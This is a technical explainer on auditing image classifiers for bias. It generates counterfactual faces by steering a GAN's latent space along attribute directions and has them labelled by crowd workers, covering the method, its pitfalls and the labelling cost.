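# Testing what an image classifier depends on by moving through a GAN's latent space and labelling the images by hand

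## What the audit measures and the parts it needs

An image classifier is a trained model that takes a picture and returns a category, such as "cat", "smiling" or "male". An auditor may want to know which visible properties of a picture the classifier's output depends on. One way to find out is to make two pictures that differ in a single property, run the classifier on both, and compare the outputs. Since about 2019, researchers have made such pictures with generative adversarial networks (GANs), models that turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. They have often needed people to label the results, because changing one property with a GAN tends to change others too.

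An audit might test whether a gender classifier would have erred on a face if the same face had longer hair. The gender classifier is the target classifier, the model under test, and hair length is an attribute, a visible property of the image. The auditor needs a counterfactual image, a version of the original in which the hair has changed and, ideally, nothing else has. The auditor also needs a correct answer to compare with the classifier's output. The answer for one face is of little interest, so the auditor repeats the comparison over many faces and averages the results to get the classifier's sensitivity to hair length.

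Sensitivity can mean a change in the classifier's error, its decision or its numerical score. A score can fall from 0.95 to 0.70 without changing the decision, and a changed decision may introduce a mistake or correct one. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) asked the hair question about a classifier that detects smiling, and measured scores and decisions. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested gender classifiers and measured errors.

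### Why labelled photographs are not enough

An auditor could try to use photographs instead of generated images, recording the hair length in each and comparing error rates. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues did this in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) for the women among 1,204 photographed parliament members from six countries. IBM's Watson gender classifier correctly classified 75% of the dark-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%.

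This comparison is between different women. The short-haired ones may also have been older or have worn less makeup, and either could produce the gap. In an observational study like this, the investigator takes the combinations of attributes as they occur, so a difference between groups shows a correlation. In these photographs, hair length was also correlated with skin type. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 72% of the dark-skinned women as short-haired, against 46% of the light-skinned women. (The 46% figure is hard to reconcile with the other results. With that share, the accuracies above would average about 95% for light-skinned women, but the paper reports 98.5%, which would need a share nearer 10%.) Anyone who compared the two skin types without accounting for hair length would therefore have attributed to skin type some of the difference that may be due to hair length.

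The usual fix is to compare only within groups that share the other attributes, as the four accuracies above do for skin type, but there are soon too few photographs to do this. Every man in the set had short hair, so the photographs provide no evidence about long-haired men. Seven attributes with two values each also make 128 combinations, which leaves an average of between nine and ten of the 1,204 photographs for each, and far fewer for the rare ones. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) give this combinatorial growth as the reason a balanced test set is typically infeasible. Even a very large collection would correct only for the attributes that someone recorded.

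An experiment changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed. Muthukumar and colleagues did this for skin type by altering the brightness of the skin pixels in photographs. Among 212 dark-skinned women, one lightening method corrected 5 of the classifier's errors and another corrected 9, so they concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect. Changing a hairstyle while leaving everything else alone was too hard, so they instead cropped the hair out of every picture. The gap between skin types persisted, and they concluded that hair length was not the cause either.

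The cropping test does not show, though, whether IBM's Watson would have classified the same woman differently if her hair had been longer. The researchers could not restrict IBM's gender service to cropped faces, so they trained new classifiers on features of those faces. Because those classifiers were never given hair, their results cannot show how another classifier uses it. Balakrishnan and colleagues studied this kind of question in their own gender classifiers, using generated faces, and reached different conclusions from those the parliamentary photographs suggest.

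### The generator and its latent space

A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced. The generator, G, takes a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image. The discriminator, D, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from G. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks train on one quantity:

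$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when D assigns high probabilities to real images x, and the second is high when D assigns low probabilities to generated images. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, with unlimited capacity, there is a single optimum, at which the generated images follow exactly the distribution of the training data and D outputs ½ for every image. Actual training only approximates this optimum. The auditor needs only G once training is done.

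An ideal generator reproduces its training data, including the correlations and gaps in it, which is a problem for an audit. Balakrishnan and colleagues randomly sampled StyleGAN2, a generator trained on the photograph collection Flickr-Faces-HQ, and found that it tended to produce Caucasian-looking faces. A set of randomly generated faces is therefore still observational data, and the auditor has to steer the generator to run an experiment.

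Steering works by moving through the latent space, the space of vectors that the generator takes as input. Nearby vectors give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line between two vectors, one handwritten digit gradually turned into another. In face generators, an attribute often has its own direction. If z gives a face and d is the direction for hair length, then G(z + λd) is, ideally, the same face with longer or shorter hair, depending on the number λ. In practice, "the same face" means the same starting vector moved along one direction. The faces are synthetic, and a plain GAN can't convert an existing photograph into a vector. Denton and colleagues had to train a separate network, an encoder, to do that.

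Moving along d often changes several attributes at once, which researchers call entanglement. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018), which introduced StyleGAN, explains one cause using a training set that contains no long-haired men. The generator draws z from a fixed distribution, usually a bell curve in every dimension, and every z it draws should give a plausible face. No region is left for the missing combination, so the mapping from vectors to faces has to curve to exclude it. A straight step towards longer hair can then change the apparent gender too.

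StyleGAN eases this by computing further vectors from z. A small eight-layer network converts z, in the space Z, into an intermediate vector w, in the space W. Because w does not have to follow a fixed distribution, training can undo much of the bending. The generator then uses w to compute style values, which set the strength of individual channels (grids of intermediate features) in each of its layers. In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) named the space of these values StyleSpace. They also scored how far each coordinate of each space captures at most one attribute, with 1 as the best score.

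| Space | What the vector is | Coordinates in a 1024 × 1024 StyleGAN2 | Disentanglement score (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | The random input | 512 | 0.31 |
| W | The intermediate vector computed from z | 512 | 0.54 |
| StyleSpace | The per-channel style values computed from w | 9,088 | 0.75 |

These scores have limits, partly because they rely on attribute values that Wu and colleagues took from pretrained classifiers, not from people. They also describe single coordinates, whereas an attribute direction may combine hundreds of them, so W could still contain a clean direction for hair length despite its middling score.

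The term "style space" has two meanings in these papers. Balakrishnan and colleagues use it for the intermediate space, W, as does Conmy (2021) in *StyleGAN-induced data-driven regularization for inverse problems*. Luo and colleagues use "Style Space" for the per-channel values. A reader comparing these papers has to check which vector each method moves.

Other types of generator can also supply the images. *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection* (2025) used StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, which is not a GAN, to test five detectors of synthetic faces for bias across facial attributes.

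### The correct answer for a face that belongs to nobody

A generated face has no true age or gender because it doesn't show a real person, so Balakrishnan and colleagues use what observers report seeing as the reference value. They point out that people readily call the Venus de Milo female and Michelangelo's David male, though both are marble. The classifier errs when its answer differs from the impression of casual observers, which Balakrishnan and colleagues argue is what face classifiers learn to predict. The audit therefore can't measure a classifier's accuracy on people whose gender or age differs from the impression they give.

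The audit should take its true labels from human observers, not from what the auditor intended to generate. In one set of images, Balakrishnan and colleagues steered the generator towards a female face, but observers labelled the result male. If the intended value had been used as the true label, a classifier that agreed with the observers would have been marked wrong. Likewise, a face counts as long-haired if people see long hair.

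A face recognition system judges whether two pictures show the same person, so auditing one also requires identity labels, which the generated images lack. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) collected these from people too. Its test set has 48,000 pairs of generated images, with 555,000 human annotations of attributes and identity.

### The steps, and the access they need

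Put in order, the audit runs as follows. The numbers are those of Balakrishnan and colleagues.

1. Choose the attributes to change and the ones to keep watch over. They changed hair length, skin colour and gender, and also recorded age, facial hair, makeup and smiling. (Whether anyone should manipulate gender in this way is disputed.)
2. Find an attribute direction for each attribute to be changed. Hand labels, meaning values given by people who looked at the images, enter here for the first time: observers rated 5,000 random generated faces, and a linear model fitted to the ratings gave the directions.
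3. Generate the images in matched sets, or transects: grids in which each axis is meant to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. They made 1,000 transects of eight images each.
4. Label the generated images. This is the second place for hand labels, and all 8,000 images got them.
5. Run the target classifier on the images.
6. Estimate the effect of each attribute from the classifier's answers and the labels.

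The first round of labelling, on random faces, shows the auditor where in the latent space long hair lies. The second, on the transects, shows whether a particular image has long hair and what else changed along with it. Mistakes in the first round matter less because they yield a poor direction, which the second round can expose, whereas a mistake in the second round distorts the reference value and therefore the estimated effect. Some audits do less labelling in one round or the other. Denton and colleagues took their directions from existing attribute annotations of celebrity photographs and inspected the finished images themselves, leaving a larger study with human raters to future work.

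Of the six steps, only running the classifier requires access to it. Black-box access is enough, meaning that the auditor can submit images and read the answers without knowing anything about the model's internals. Commercial services typically offer this. How much the auditor can measure depends on the form of the answer. The Watson service returned a score between 0 and 1 for the face being male. Muthukumar and colleagues note that two other commercial gender classifiers gave no scores. With those, an auditor could count changed decisions and errors but could not detect smaller changes that left the decision the same. Because the images do not depend on the classifier, one labelled set can be used to test any number of classifiers. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two with theirs. They left out commercial systems, partly because such systems can change without notice, which would make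 the test impossible to repeat.

Several later methods also need the classifier's gradients, which give the rate at which its output changes with each pixel of the input. The chain rule extends these gradients through the generator to show which way to move the latent vector to change the prediction most. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, use this to search for a direction while both networks stay fixed. Luo and colleagues adjust the strength of several attributes at once and require a target classifier that is differentiable from end to end. *Explaining in Style* (2021) includes the classifier in the generator's training, with a penalty whenever the classifier's output on a generated image departs from the requested value. Gradients have to pass through the classifier for that penalty to correct the generator by ordinary training.

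In practice, these methods are for people who have the model's weights. Anyone else can train a substitute and examine that, as Muthukumar and colleagues did to study a gender classifier. Their substitute correctly classified 70.5% of the dark-skinned women, compared with 82.5% for Watson, the commercial model, so their findings about the substitute may not hold for Watson.

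## Finding attribute directions and generating matched images

To give a generated face longer hair, an auditor has to know which way to move its latent vector, and the numbers in that vector carry no names. The usual way to find the direction is to fit a linear model to labelled examples:

1. Draw a few thousand random latent vectors and generate an image from each.
2. Get a value for the attribute in every image, either graded (hair length on a scale from 0 to 1) or binary (beard or no beard).
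3. Fit a linear model that predicts this value from the latent vector.
4. Take the model's coefficients, scaled to length one, as the attribute direction.

### Fitting the hyperplane

A linear model gives every latent vector z a score,

$$s(z) = n \cdot z + b$$

where n holds the coefficients and b is an offset. The vectors with a score of zero form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. For a binary attribute the hyperplane is the boundary between faces with the attribute and faces without it, and for a graded one it marks a neutral value. The vector n is the hyperplane's normal, which means that it stands perpendicular to the surface. If n has length one, the score is the signed distance from the hyperplane. Moving t units along n then changes the score by exactly t, and no other direction changes it faster.

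Ridge regression suits graded attributes. It finds the n and b that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. Without the penalty, the model could fit much of the noise, because it has a coefficient for each of 512 coordinates and only a few thousand noisy ratings. For binary attributes, a support vector machine (SVM) finds the hyperplane that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Balakrishnan and colleagues used regression for age, gender, skin colour and hair length. For facial hair, makeup and smiling, they got better results by splitting the ratings into two groups and fitting an SVM.

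Later papers usually credit the practice of editing faces along such a normal to InterFaceGAN, a framework that *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, set it out at greater length. They assume that an attribute's strength in the image, f, rises in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane, so that

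$$f(G(z + \alpha n)) = f(G(z)) + \lambda\alpha$$

for some positive constant λ. To test the idea they generated 500,000 faces and had another model score five attributes. They then fitted an SVM for each attribute to the faces with the 10,000 highest and 10,000 lowest scores, keeping 30% of these back. With an older generator than StyleGAN, every hyperplane sorted more than 95% of the held-back faces correctly, but the guarantee for the other 480,000 was only 75%. Many of those faces are ambiguous, and the scoring model makes mistakes on them too, so the lower figure doesn't say much against the linear assumption.

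A direction that separates faces well by attribute may still edit them poorly. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) compared the SVM normal with a cruder direction, the average vector of images with the attribute minus the average of those without it. The SVM normal did better on fine changes such as rosy cheeks, while the cruder direction did better on baldness and beards. The paper suggests that an SVM can separate the groups using a few very informative coordinates and neglect others that a large change needs. The comparison was visual and used a text-to-image model, not StyleGAN, but an auditor has the same reason to look at the edited faces before trusting a direction.

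### Labelled photographs or labelled generated faces

The labels in step 2 can come from existing photographs. Denton and colleagues used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, each labelled for 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained their encoder, E, to recover random vectors z from the generated images G(z) by minimising the distance between z and E(G(z)). They ran the encoder on CelebA photographs and, for each attribute, collected 800 vectors from faces with it and 800 from faces without it. They fitted a linear classifier to 80% of these vectors to get the attribute's direction, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

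This needs no new labelling, but each label describes a photograph that the vector only approximates. Shen and colleagues point out that GANs do not capture the full diversity of real images, which makes it difficult to recover a photograph perfectly. If the encoder's version of a long-haired woman has shorter hair than the photograph, her vector is used in the fit with the wrong label. The encoder had also been trained only on generated images, so photographs were unfamiliar input.

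Balakrishnan and colleagues avoided the encoder by having people label 5,000 generated faces. The auditor then knows the exact vector behind each image, and the label describes the image that vector produces. People can also rate, on a graded scale, attributes that no existing collection records. The team decided against using a classifier to label the faces, because any errors it made in telling attributes apart would carry over into the directions.

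Attributes are still correlated in both kinds of example. If most of the faces with heavy makeup belong to women, the direction that best separates makeup from no makeup is partly a gender direction. Denton and colleagues partly corrected for this by choosing examples so that faces with and without each attribute were equally likely to be smiling and equally likely to be labelled male. Moving along the makeup direction then kept facial expressions fairly constant, but sometimes still changed beards and hair length.

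Another correction changes the model instead of the examples. In *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation*, Kirchner, Gudi and colleagues (2026) edited single facial movements, such as raising the inner part of the eyebrows. These movements often occur together, so when the researchers fitted a direction for one, they gave the model the labels of the related movements as extra inputs. Those labels could then account for the shared part of the pattern, and the latent coefficients described the rest.

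### From directions to transects

With a hair direction in hand, an auditor could draw random faces and move each of them one unit. That makes every edit relative to wherever the face started. Short hair might become medium while medium hair becomes long, and the two changes would count as the same. Denton and colleagues worked this way, adding between −1 and 1 units of a direction to random vectors. Balakrishnan and colleagues instead brought every random vector to a common starting score and stepped from there to fixed scores. Their algorithm for a transect over several attributes runs as follows:

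1. Draw a random vector.
2. Move it to the nearest point where the scores of all the chosen attributes are zero, which is the intersection of their hyperplanes.
3. Choose a few scores for each attribute, and compute a latent vector for every combination of them.
4. Generate an image from each of these vectors.

For one attribute, step 2 subtracts s(z)n from z, which gives a point on the hyperplane when n has length one. With two attributes, projecting onto one hyperplane can change the score for the other. For example, in a two-dimensional latent space, let the hair normal be (1, 0), the gender normal (0.6, 0.8), and both offsets zero. Starting from (1, 1), projecting onto the hair hyperplane gives (0, 1), where the hair score is zero but the gender score is 0.8. Projecting onto the gender hyperplane then gives (−0.48, 0.36), where the gender score is zero but the hair score is −0.48. Projecting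 onto the hair hyperplane again gives (0, 0.36), which is closer to the intersection than (0, 1) was, and further rounds keep shrinking the error. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that fewer than 50 rounds were enough. They chose repeated projection because they knew of no simple formula for many hyperplanes, but solving a system of linear equations, one per attribute, would give the same point directly, as long as no normal is a linear combination of the others.

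In the two-dimensional example, the intersection is a single point, so every transect would start from the same face. In a 512-dimensional space, the intersection of three hyperplanes has 509 dimensions, so the starting faces can still differ in other ways.

The 1,000 transects that Balakrishnan and colleagues made were grids of 2 × 2 × 2 images, all with the same scores:

| Attribute | Lower score | Upper score | Intended change |
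|---|---|---|---|
| Skin colour | −1.5 | 1.7 | Pale to dark |
| Hair length | −0.5 | 0 | Short to medium |
| Gender | −1.75 | 1.75 | Male to female |

Each transect contains four pairs of images that should differ only in hair length, one for each combination of skin colour and gender, so the whole set contains 4,000 such pairs. The same holds for the other two attributes. The upper hair score is 0, so the longer-haired faces lie on the neutral hyperplane. The experiment therefore compared short hair with medium hair, and could have missed errors that a classifier makes only on very long hair.

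### Orthogonalisation

In the example with two latent dimensions, suppose the auditor moves a face one unit along the hair normal, (1, 0). The hair score rises by 1, but the gender score also rises, by (1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = 0.6. If a higher gender score means more feminine, the face also looks more feminine. This happens because the two normals are not perpendicular, so any step along one has a component along the other.

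Orthogonalisation replaces the hair normal with a direction perpendicular to the gender normal, by subtracting the part they share:

$$(1, 0) - 0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, -0.48)$$

This vector has length 0.8, and dividing by that gives the unit direction (0.8, −0.6). Moving one unit along it changes the gender score by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0 and the hair score by 0.8, so moving 1.25 units changes the hair score by 1 without changing the gender score. With more attributes, the auditor subtracts from the hair normal its projection onto the span of all the other normals.

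Balakrishnan and colleagues compute each image of a transect from the starting point z₀ as

$$G\left(z_0 + \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\langle v_k, n_k \rangle}\,\frac{v_k}{\lVert v_k \rVert}\right)$$

where, for attribute k, c is the chosen score, n the normal and v the corrected direction. The angle brackets denote the dot product. Dividing by it lengthens the step to make up for the change of direction, as the factor 1.25 did above. The formula reaches the chosen score only if v has length one. With the unit direction (0.8, −0.6) and a chosen hair score of 1, the dot product is 0.8 and the hair score changes by 1, as it should. With the unscaled vector (0.64, −0.48), the dot product is 0.64 and the hair score changes by 1.25. Anyone implementing the method should scale the vectors first.

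In Balakrishnan and colleagues' sample images, shortening the hair along the uncorrected normal also made faces look more masculine, and the corrected direction removed this effect. The correction made little visible difference for skin colour, whose normal was already nearly perpendicular to the others. It works only for attributes that someone labelled, and only as far as a linear score describes them. Even with the correction, men's faces sometimes acquired beards along with longer hair.

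It can also weaken the edit when two attributes really overlap, as Kirchner and colleagues warn. The closer the two unit normals are in direction, the longer the corrected step has to be. In the example, their dot product was 0.6 and the step had to be 1.25 times as long. With a dot product of 0.95, it would have to be about 3.2 times as long, which could move the vector into a region where the generator no longer makes a convincing face.

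Deciding what to hold fixed is harder. Longer hair may itself make a face look more feminine. If it does, keeping perceived gender constant while lengthening the hair requires making some other feature, perhaps the jaw, more masculine. The two images would then differ in more than hair, and a changed prediction could be due to the jaw. Kirchner and colleagues draw a similar distinction when fitting directions. They control for movements that tend to accompany the one they want, but avoid controlling for anything it helps to cause, such as a look of surprise. By that rule, whether to orthogonalise hair against perceived gender depends on how much of the perception comes from the hair.

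### Choosing the space, the step size and the number of levels

The same procedure works in Z or in W. Balakrishnan and colleagues drew their 5,000 random vectors in Z but fitted the attribute directions and moved along them in W, because they found that W separated attributes better. Shen and colleagues found that the two spaces behave similarly near the hyperplane. Further away, turning a head in Z could change the person's skin colour, while W performed better. They also used a face recognition model to measure how much an edit altered the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing age or gender altered identity less in W (0.28 and 0.40) than in Z (0.47 and 0.51), but turning the head altered it more in W (0.46) than in Z (0.41).

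The two groups report different effects from orthogonalising directions in W. Shen and colleagues found that the normals of their five attributes were already almost perpendicular, so orthogonalising barely changed them. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that it visibly improved their hair edits. The difference could arise because hair length was not among Shen and colleagues' five attributes, or because the groups used different versions of StyleGAN and different sources of labels. Shen and colleagues also report that making a face older in W could still add eyeglasses, although the two normals were nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular directions therefore do not guarantee that the attributes will change independently in the images.

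The step must be large enough for people to notice the difference but small enough not to damage the face. In Z, the distribution of the random vectors suggests a limit. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one vector in a million lies more than five units from any given hyperplane, so the generator has had almost no training beyond that distance. When they moved faces too far, the result no longer looked like the same person. W has no such simple rule, and Balakrishnan and colleagues set their scores by trial and error, aiming for a full range of appearance in most faces. No setting suits every face, and after labelling they discarded 2,287 of the 8,000 images because these looked fake or fell between the intended categories.

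Other methods adapt the step size to the face. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a method for adding beards that takes a larger step when the face starts far on the beardless side of the hyperplane and a smaller one when it starts near or past it. Kirchner and colleagues first give every synthetic face a neutral expression and then add a movement, which serves the same purpose as starting a transect on the hyperplanes. Even then, equal steps may not produce equal visible changes. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (2025), which fits a direction for age in W, cautions that positions along it may not correspond linearly to years.

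With five levels of hair length, an auditor can see whether the classifier's response rises steadily or jumps at some length, whereas two levels give only a single difference. But the number of images in a transect is the number of levels raised to the power of the number of attributes, so three attributes need 8 images at two levels and 125 at five. Because people were going to label every image, Balakrishnan and colleagues used five levels to illustrate transects of one or two attributes and only two levels for the experiment with three.

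### Editing StyleSpace channels instead

A direction in W feeds into every layer of the generator, which is one reason it tends to change several things at once. But Shen and colleagues found that applying the gender direction to just two of StyleGAN's 18 layers changed the gender score by 0.44, almost as much as the 0.45 from applying it to all of them.

StyleSpace allows much finer edits, because the auditor can change one channel of one layer. Wu and colleagues found that 3,040 of the 9,088 channels affect only colour. Of the rest, they identified 1,871 that act mainly on one region of a face image, and 21% of these act on hair. Separate channels control an ear's visibility, its shape and whether it has an earring. The team found these region channels by comparing each channel's effect on the pixels with a map of the image's regions. This required no attribute labels, but someone still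 has to look at what each channel does.

To find the channel for a chosen attribute, Wu and colleagues need only 10 to 30 example images that show it. They express each example's channel values as deviations from the average over generated images, in standard deviations. They then rank the channels by

$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu_u|}{\sigma_u}$$

where μ is the mean deviation of channel u over the examples and σ is the spread. A channel ranks high if the examples all depart from the average in the same direction by a similar amount. No examples without the attribute are necessary, which helps because "not blond", for instance, covers every other hair colour. For smiles, sideburns and grey hair, 20 examples put a correct channel among the top five more than 92% of the time, provided that the search covered only channels acting on the relevant part of the face.

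The researchers examined the 30 top-ranked channels for each of 26 attributes. For 16 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled only that attribute. They found none for the other ten, including "young" and "chubby". Some hairstyle attributes, such as bangs and a receding hairline, had several such channels, each producing a different version of the style. An auditor could therefore use a single channel to turn hair grey, but would need a fitted direction or a combination of channels to change apparent age.

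Wu and colleagues also compared their channels with InterFaceGAN and with GANSpace, which finds directions without labels by analysing how the generator's vectors vary. They used each method to change gender, grey hair or lipstick by the same amount, then used pretrained classifiers to measure how much the other attributes changed. Editing a single channel changed the other attributes least for all three. In the sample images, InterFaceGAN added wrinkles along with grey hair, while the StyleSpace gender edit did not change the hairstyle. This is encouraging for an audit of hair and gender, but the comparison relies on classifiers' measurements and covers only three attributes, each of which has a single channel that controls it.

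Later work supports the idea that a few channels account for much of the change in an attribute. *Generative Fields* (2025) found this for pose and expression in StyleGAN2. *Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) reports channels that control mouth opening, eye direction and eye size in a generator of monkey faces. The researchers found these channels by changing one at a time and looking at the results.

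### Newer ways to edit one attribute

Much of the recent work either abandons straight-line movement through latent space or applies it to another kind of generator. *StyleAutoEncoder for manipulating image attributes using pre-trained StyleGAN* (2024) trains an extra network that re-encodes StyleGAN's latent vectors so that each labelled attribute has its own coordinate. *AttDiff-GAN* (2026) replaces attribute directions with a trained editing network, on the grounds that the directions are often not perpendicular and that moving along them changes other attributes. *Training-Free Disentangled Text-Guided Image Editing via Sparse Latent Constraints* (2025) keeps StyleGAN2 but limits how much of the latent vector an edit can change. Without such limits, adding bangs to a man's face also changed layers associated with gender and makeup.

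Diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, now have their own version of attribute directions, called sliders. *SliderEdit++* (2026) traces sliders back to the work on GANs. Attributes can still interfere with each other, as they did in GANs. Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *CompSlider*, found that this happens when separate sliders are adjusted one after another, so they set several at once. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (2025) instead trains a network in which each facial attribute activates its own small set of units.

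Fitted directions, with the corrections described above, have also transferred to a diffusion autoencoder, a generator that comes with an encoder and so reconstructs photographs well. Kirchner and colleagues fitted the directions with ridge regression and SVMs. The average absolute correlation between facial movements was 0.16 in real photographs and 0.09 in their generated images. Software measured the movements instead of human annotators. The edits removed a little under half of the unwanted correlation, so an auditor would still have to check what else had changed in each image.

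In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) define each attribute by a formula on the pixels and train a slider to change that measurement while keeping the others still. They then calibrate the step sizes so that the same setting on different sliders produces a comparable change relative to how much each property varies naturally. Across five sliders (brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint), the intended property changed on average 2.59 times as much as whichever of the others changed most, compared with 1.50 for the best competing method. When three sliders were moved together, all three properties changed in the requested direction 86.1% of the time.

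An audit could use this kind of calibration instead of trial and error, for example to test whether a classifier depends on lighting. Hair length and apparent age have no such pixel formula, so a person or another model still has to rate how much each image has changed.

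## Labelling the generated images by hand and what it costs

An image's intended values, which follow from the scores the auditor chose for it, can't serve as its labels because the same score looks different on different faces. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the size of the visible change varied from one transect to another. The face they meant to be female but observers saw as male is an extreme case. Intended values also cover only the attributes the auditor meant to change, so they don't record a beard that appeared along with longer hair.

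Such mismatches can make a classifier look biased when it isn't, even when the results are averaged over many faces. Suppose a generator is meant to produce women's faces, but people see 10% of the short-haired ones and 2% of the long-haired ones as male. A gender classifier that agreed with people on every image would have apparent error rates of 10% and 2% when scored against the intended gender. The auditor would report that short hair raises the error by eight percentage points, when the whole difference comes from the generator.

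### What the workers rated

Balakrishnan and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, through Amazon's labelling service SageMaker Ground Truth. Each worker judged one attribute of an image at a time, and five workers made each judgement. The team mentions seven attributes but lists eight judgements: gender, facial hair, skin colour, age, makeup, smiling, hair length and how fake the image looked. The cost depends on all eight, which at five workers each make the 40 ratings per image that the team reports.

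The scales had between three and six levels. Age had six, from children to senior citizens, and skin colour followed the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Gender had five, so that workers could express doubt about an ambiguous face. The team used a single scale from male to female because its observers could not reliably report anything beyond that. The team does not claim that these divisions are the best.

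### How far the workers agreed, and which images survived

A generated face has no true hair length to check the ratings against, so the main evidence for their quality is that different people give similar answers. Balakrishnan and colleagues rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the five ratings for each image. For most attributes, the median was near 0.1. On a five-level scale, where neighbouring levels are 0.25 apart, the standard deviation is 0.1 when four workers choose the same level and the fifth chooses the one next to it. If the workers judge independently, the average of five such ratings has a standard error of 0.1/√5, or about 0.045.

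The team had also run a pilot on a single transect of 13 images, collecting nine ratings of hair length, gender and skin colour for each image. The answers usually fell on one level or two neighbouring ones, with very few outliers. The raters, who all came from one marketplace, largely agreed, but people elsewhere might judge the age or gender of the same faces differently.

The ratings also decided which images stayed in the test. The team removed an image if any of these conditions held:

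- Its average fakeness was 0.75 or more, the value for "likely fake".
- Its average rating for gender or skin colour lay between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Its average rating for hair length lay between 0.3 and 0.5.

This left 5,713 of the 8,000 images. The team then removed the images of children and teenagers, because the photographs of parliament members used for comparison show only adults. The final set had 5,335 images.

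Removing the middle of each scale makes the labels more reliable. The gap between short and long hair is 0.2 wide, more than four times the standard error of a typical average, so chance disagreement will rarely move an image from one group to the other. But the removal also limits which errors the audit can find, because a gender classifier probably errs most on androgynous faces, which the experiment excludes.

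Removing images also breaks up matched sets. If every image had the same independent chance of removal, only about 7% of the transects would still have all eight images when 5,713 images remained, and about half the pairs would be intact. The real figures are probably better, since a starting face that looks fake is likely to look fake in several of its versions. Still, an auditor who wants complete pairs has to generate and label many more images than the analysis will use.

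### The bill

The two rounds of labelling covered 13,000 images, so the number of ratings was

$$13{,}000 \times 8 \times 5 = 520{,}000$$

Workers received 1.2 cents per rating, which comes to $6,240 before platform fees. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that workers earned $10 to $15 an hour, so the job took 416 to 624 hours of work, or about three to four seconds per rating. That speed is plausible for simple judgements, since annotators in *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) took 3.8 seconds on average to mark which meanings of an ambiguous word appeared in a generated image. Ratings came in on Mechanical Turk at 10 to 20 a second, and the whole job was finished in about ten hours over two sessions, so some 40 to 60 people must have been working at any one time.

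The rate of 1.2 cents is the lowest on the list of task prices in AWS's *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice*, which includes prices as high as $2.40. At such low pay, fees matter. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* gives a fee of 20%, with a minimum of one cent per assignment, meaning one worker's completion of one task. If every rating were its own assignment, the minimum would apply and the total would be $11,440. Putting at least five ratings into each assignment would reduce the fee to 20% and the total to $7,488. (The study went through SageMaker Ground Truth, which may have charged differently, so the team may have paid neither amount.)

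The table shows how the labour grows with the design, at the same rate of pay and with five ratings per judgement.

| What people label | Images | Ratings | Pay | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faces, to find the directions | 5,000 | 200,000 | $2,400 | 160–240 |
| 1,000 transects of 8 images | 8,000 | 320,000 | $3,840 | 256–384 |
| One more attribute in all of these images | 13,000 | 65,000 | $780 | 52–78 |
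| 1,000 transects of 125 images | 125,000 | 5,000,000 | $60,000 | 4,000–6,000 |

Labelling one more attribute is cheap, but the auditor has to notice that it is missing. After collecting their ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that their method tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A gender classifier might use earrings as a cue and do unusually well on those women, and the analysis could not account for this without earring labels. Labelling the 5,335 remaining images would cost about $320 and would be enough for the analysis. Labelling all 13,000 images would cost $780 and would also let the team fit an earring direction and orthogonalise the other directions against it.

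Finer grids cost far more, as the last row shows for five levels on three axes. An auditor could stay within the original budget by making only 64 transects of this size, which again gives 8,000 images, but the result would be based on 64 starting faces instead of 1,000.

### When the labour becomes an obstacle

Balakrishnan and colleagues call the number of ratings "rather formidable" but found that it was no obstacle in practice. They asked about things that almost anyone can judge in a few seconds, and they needed the answers for only one experiment. Some audits ask about things that are harder to judge or need labels for more than one experiment.

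A classifier for medical images may need physicians or other specialists to label the images. At an assumed $100 an hour, the same 416 to 624 hours would cost $41,600 to $62,400, even if specialists took only three or four seconds per judgement. Studies with trained raters tend to be much smaller. In *CAS-IQA* (2025), three biomedical engineering graduate students rated 3,565 synthetic angiograms (X-ray images of blood vessels) on three aspects of quality, giving 32,085 ratings, about 6% of the number in the face study.

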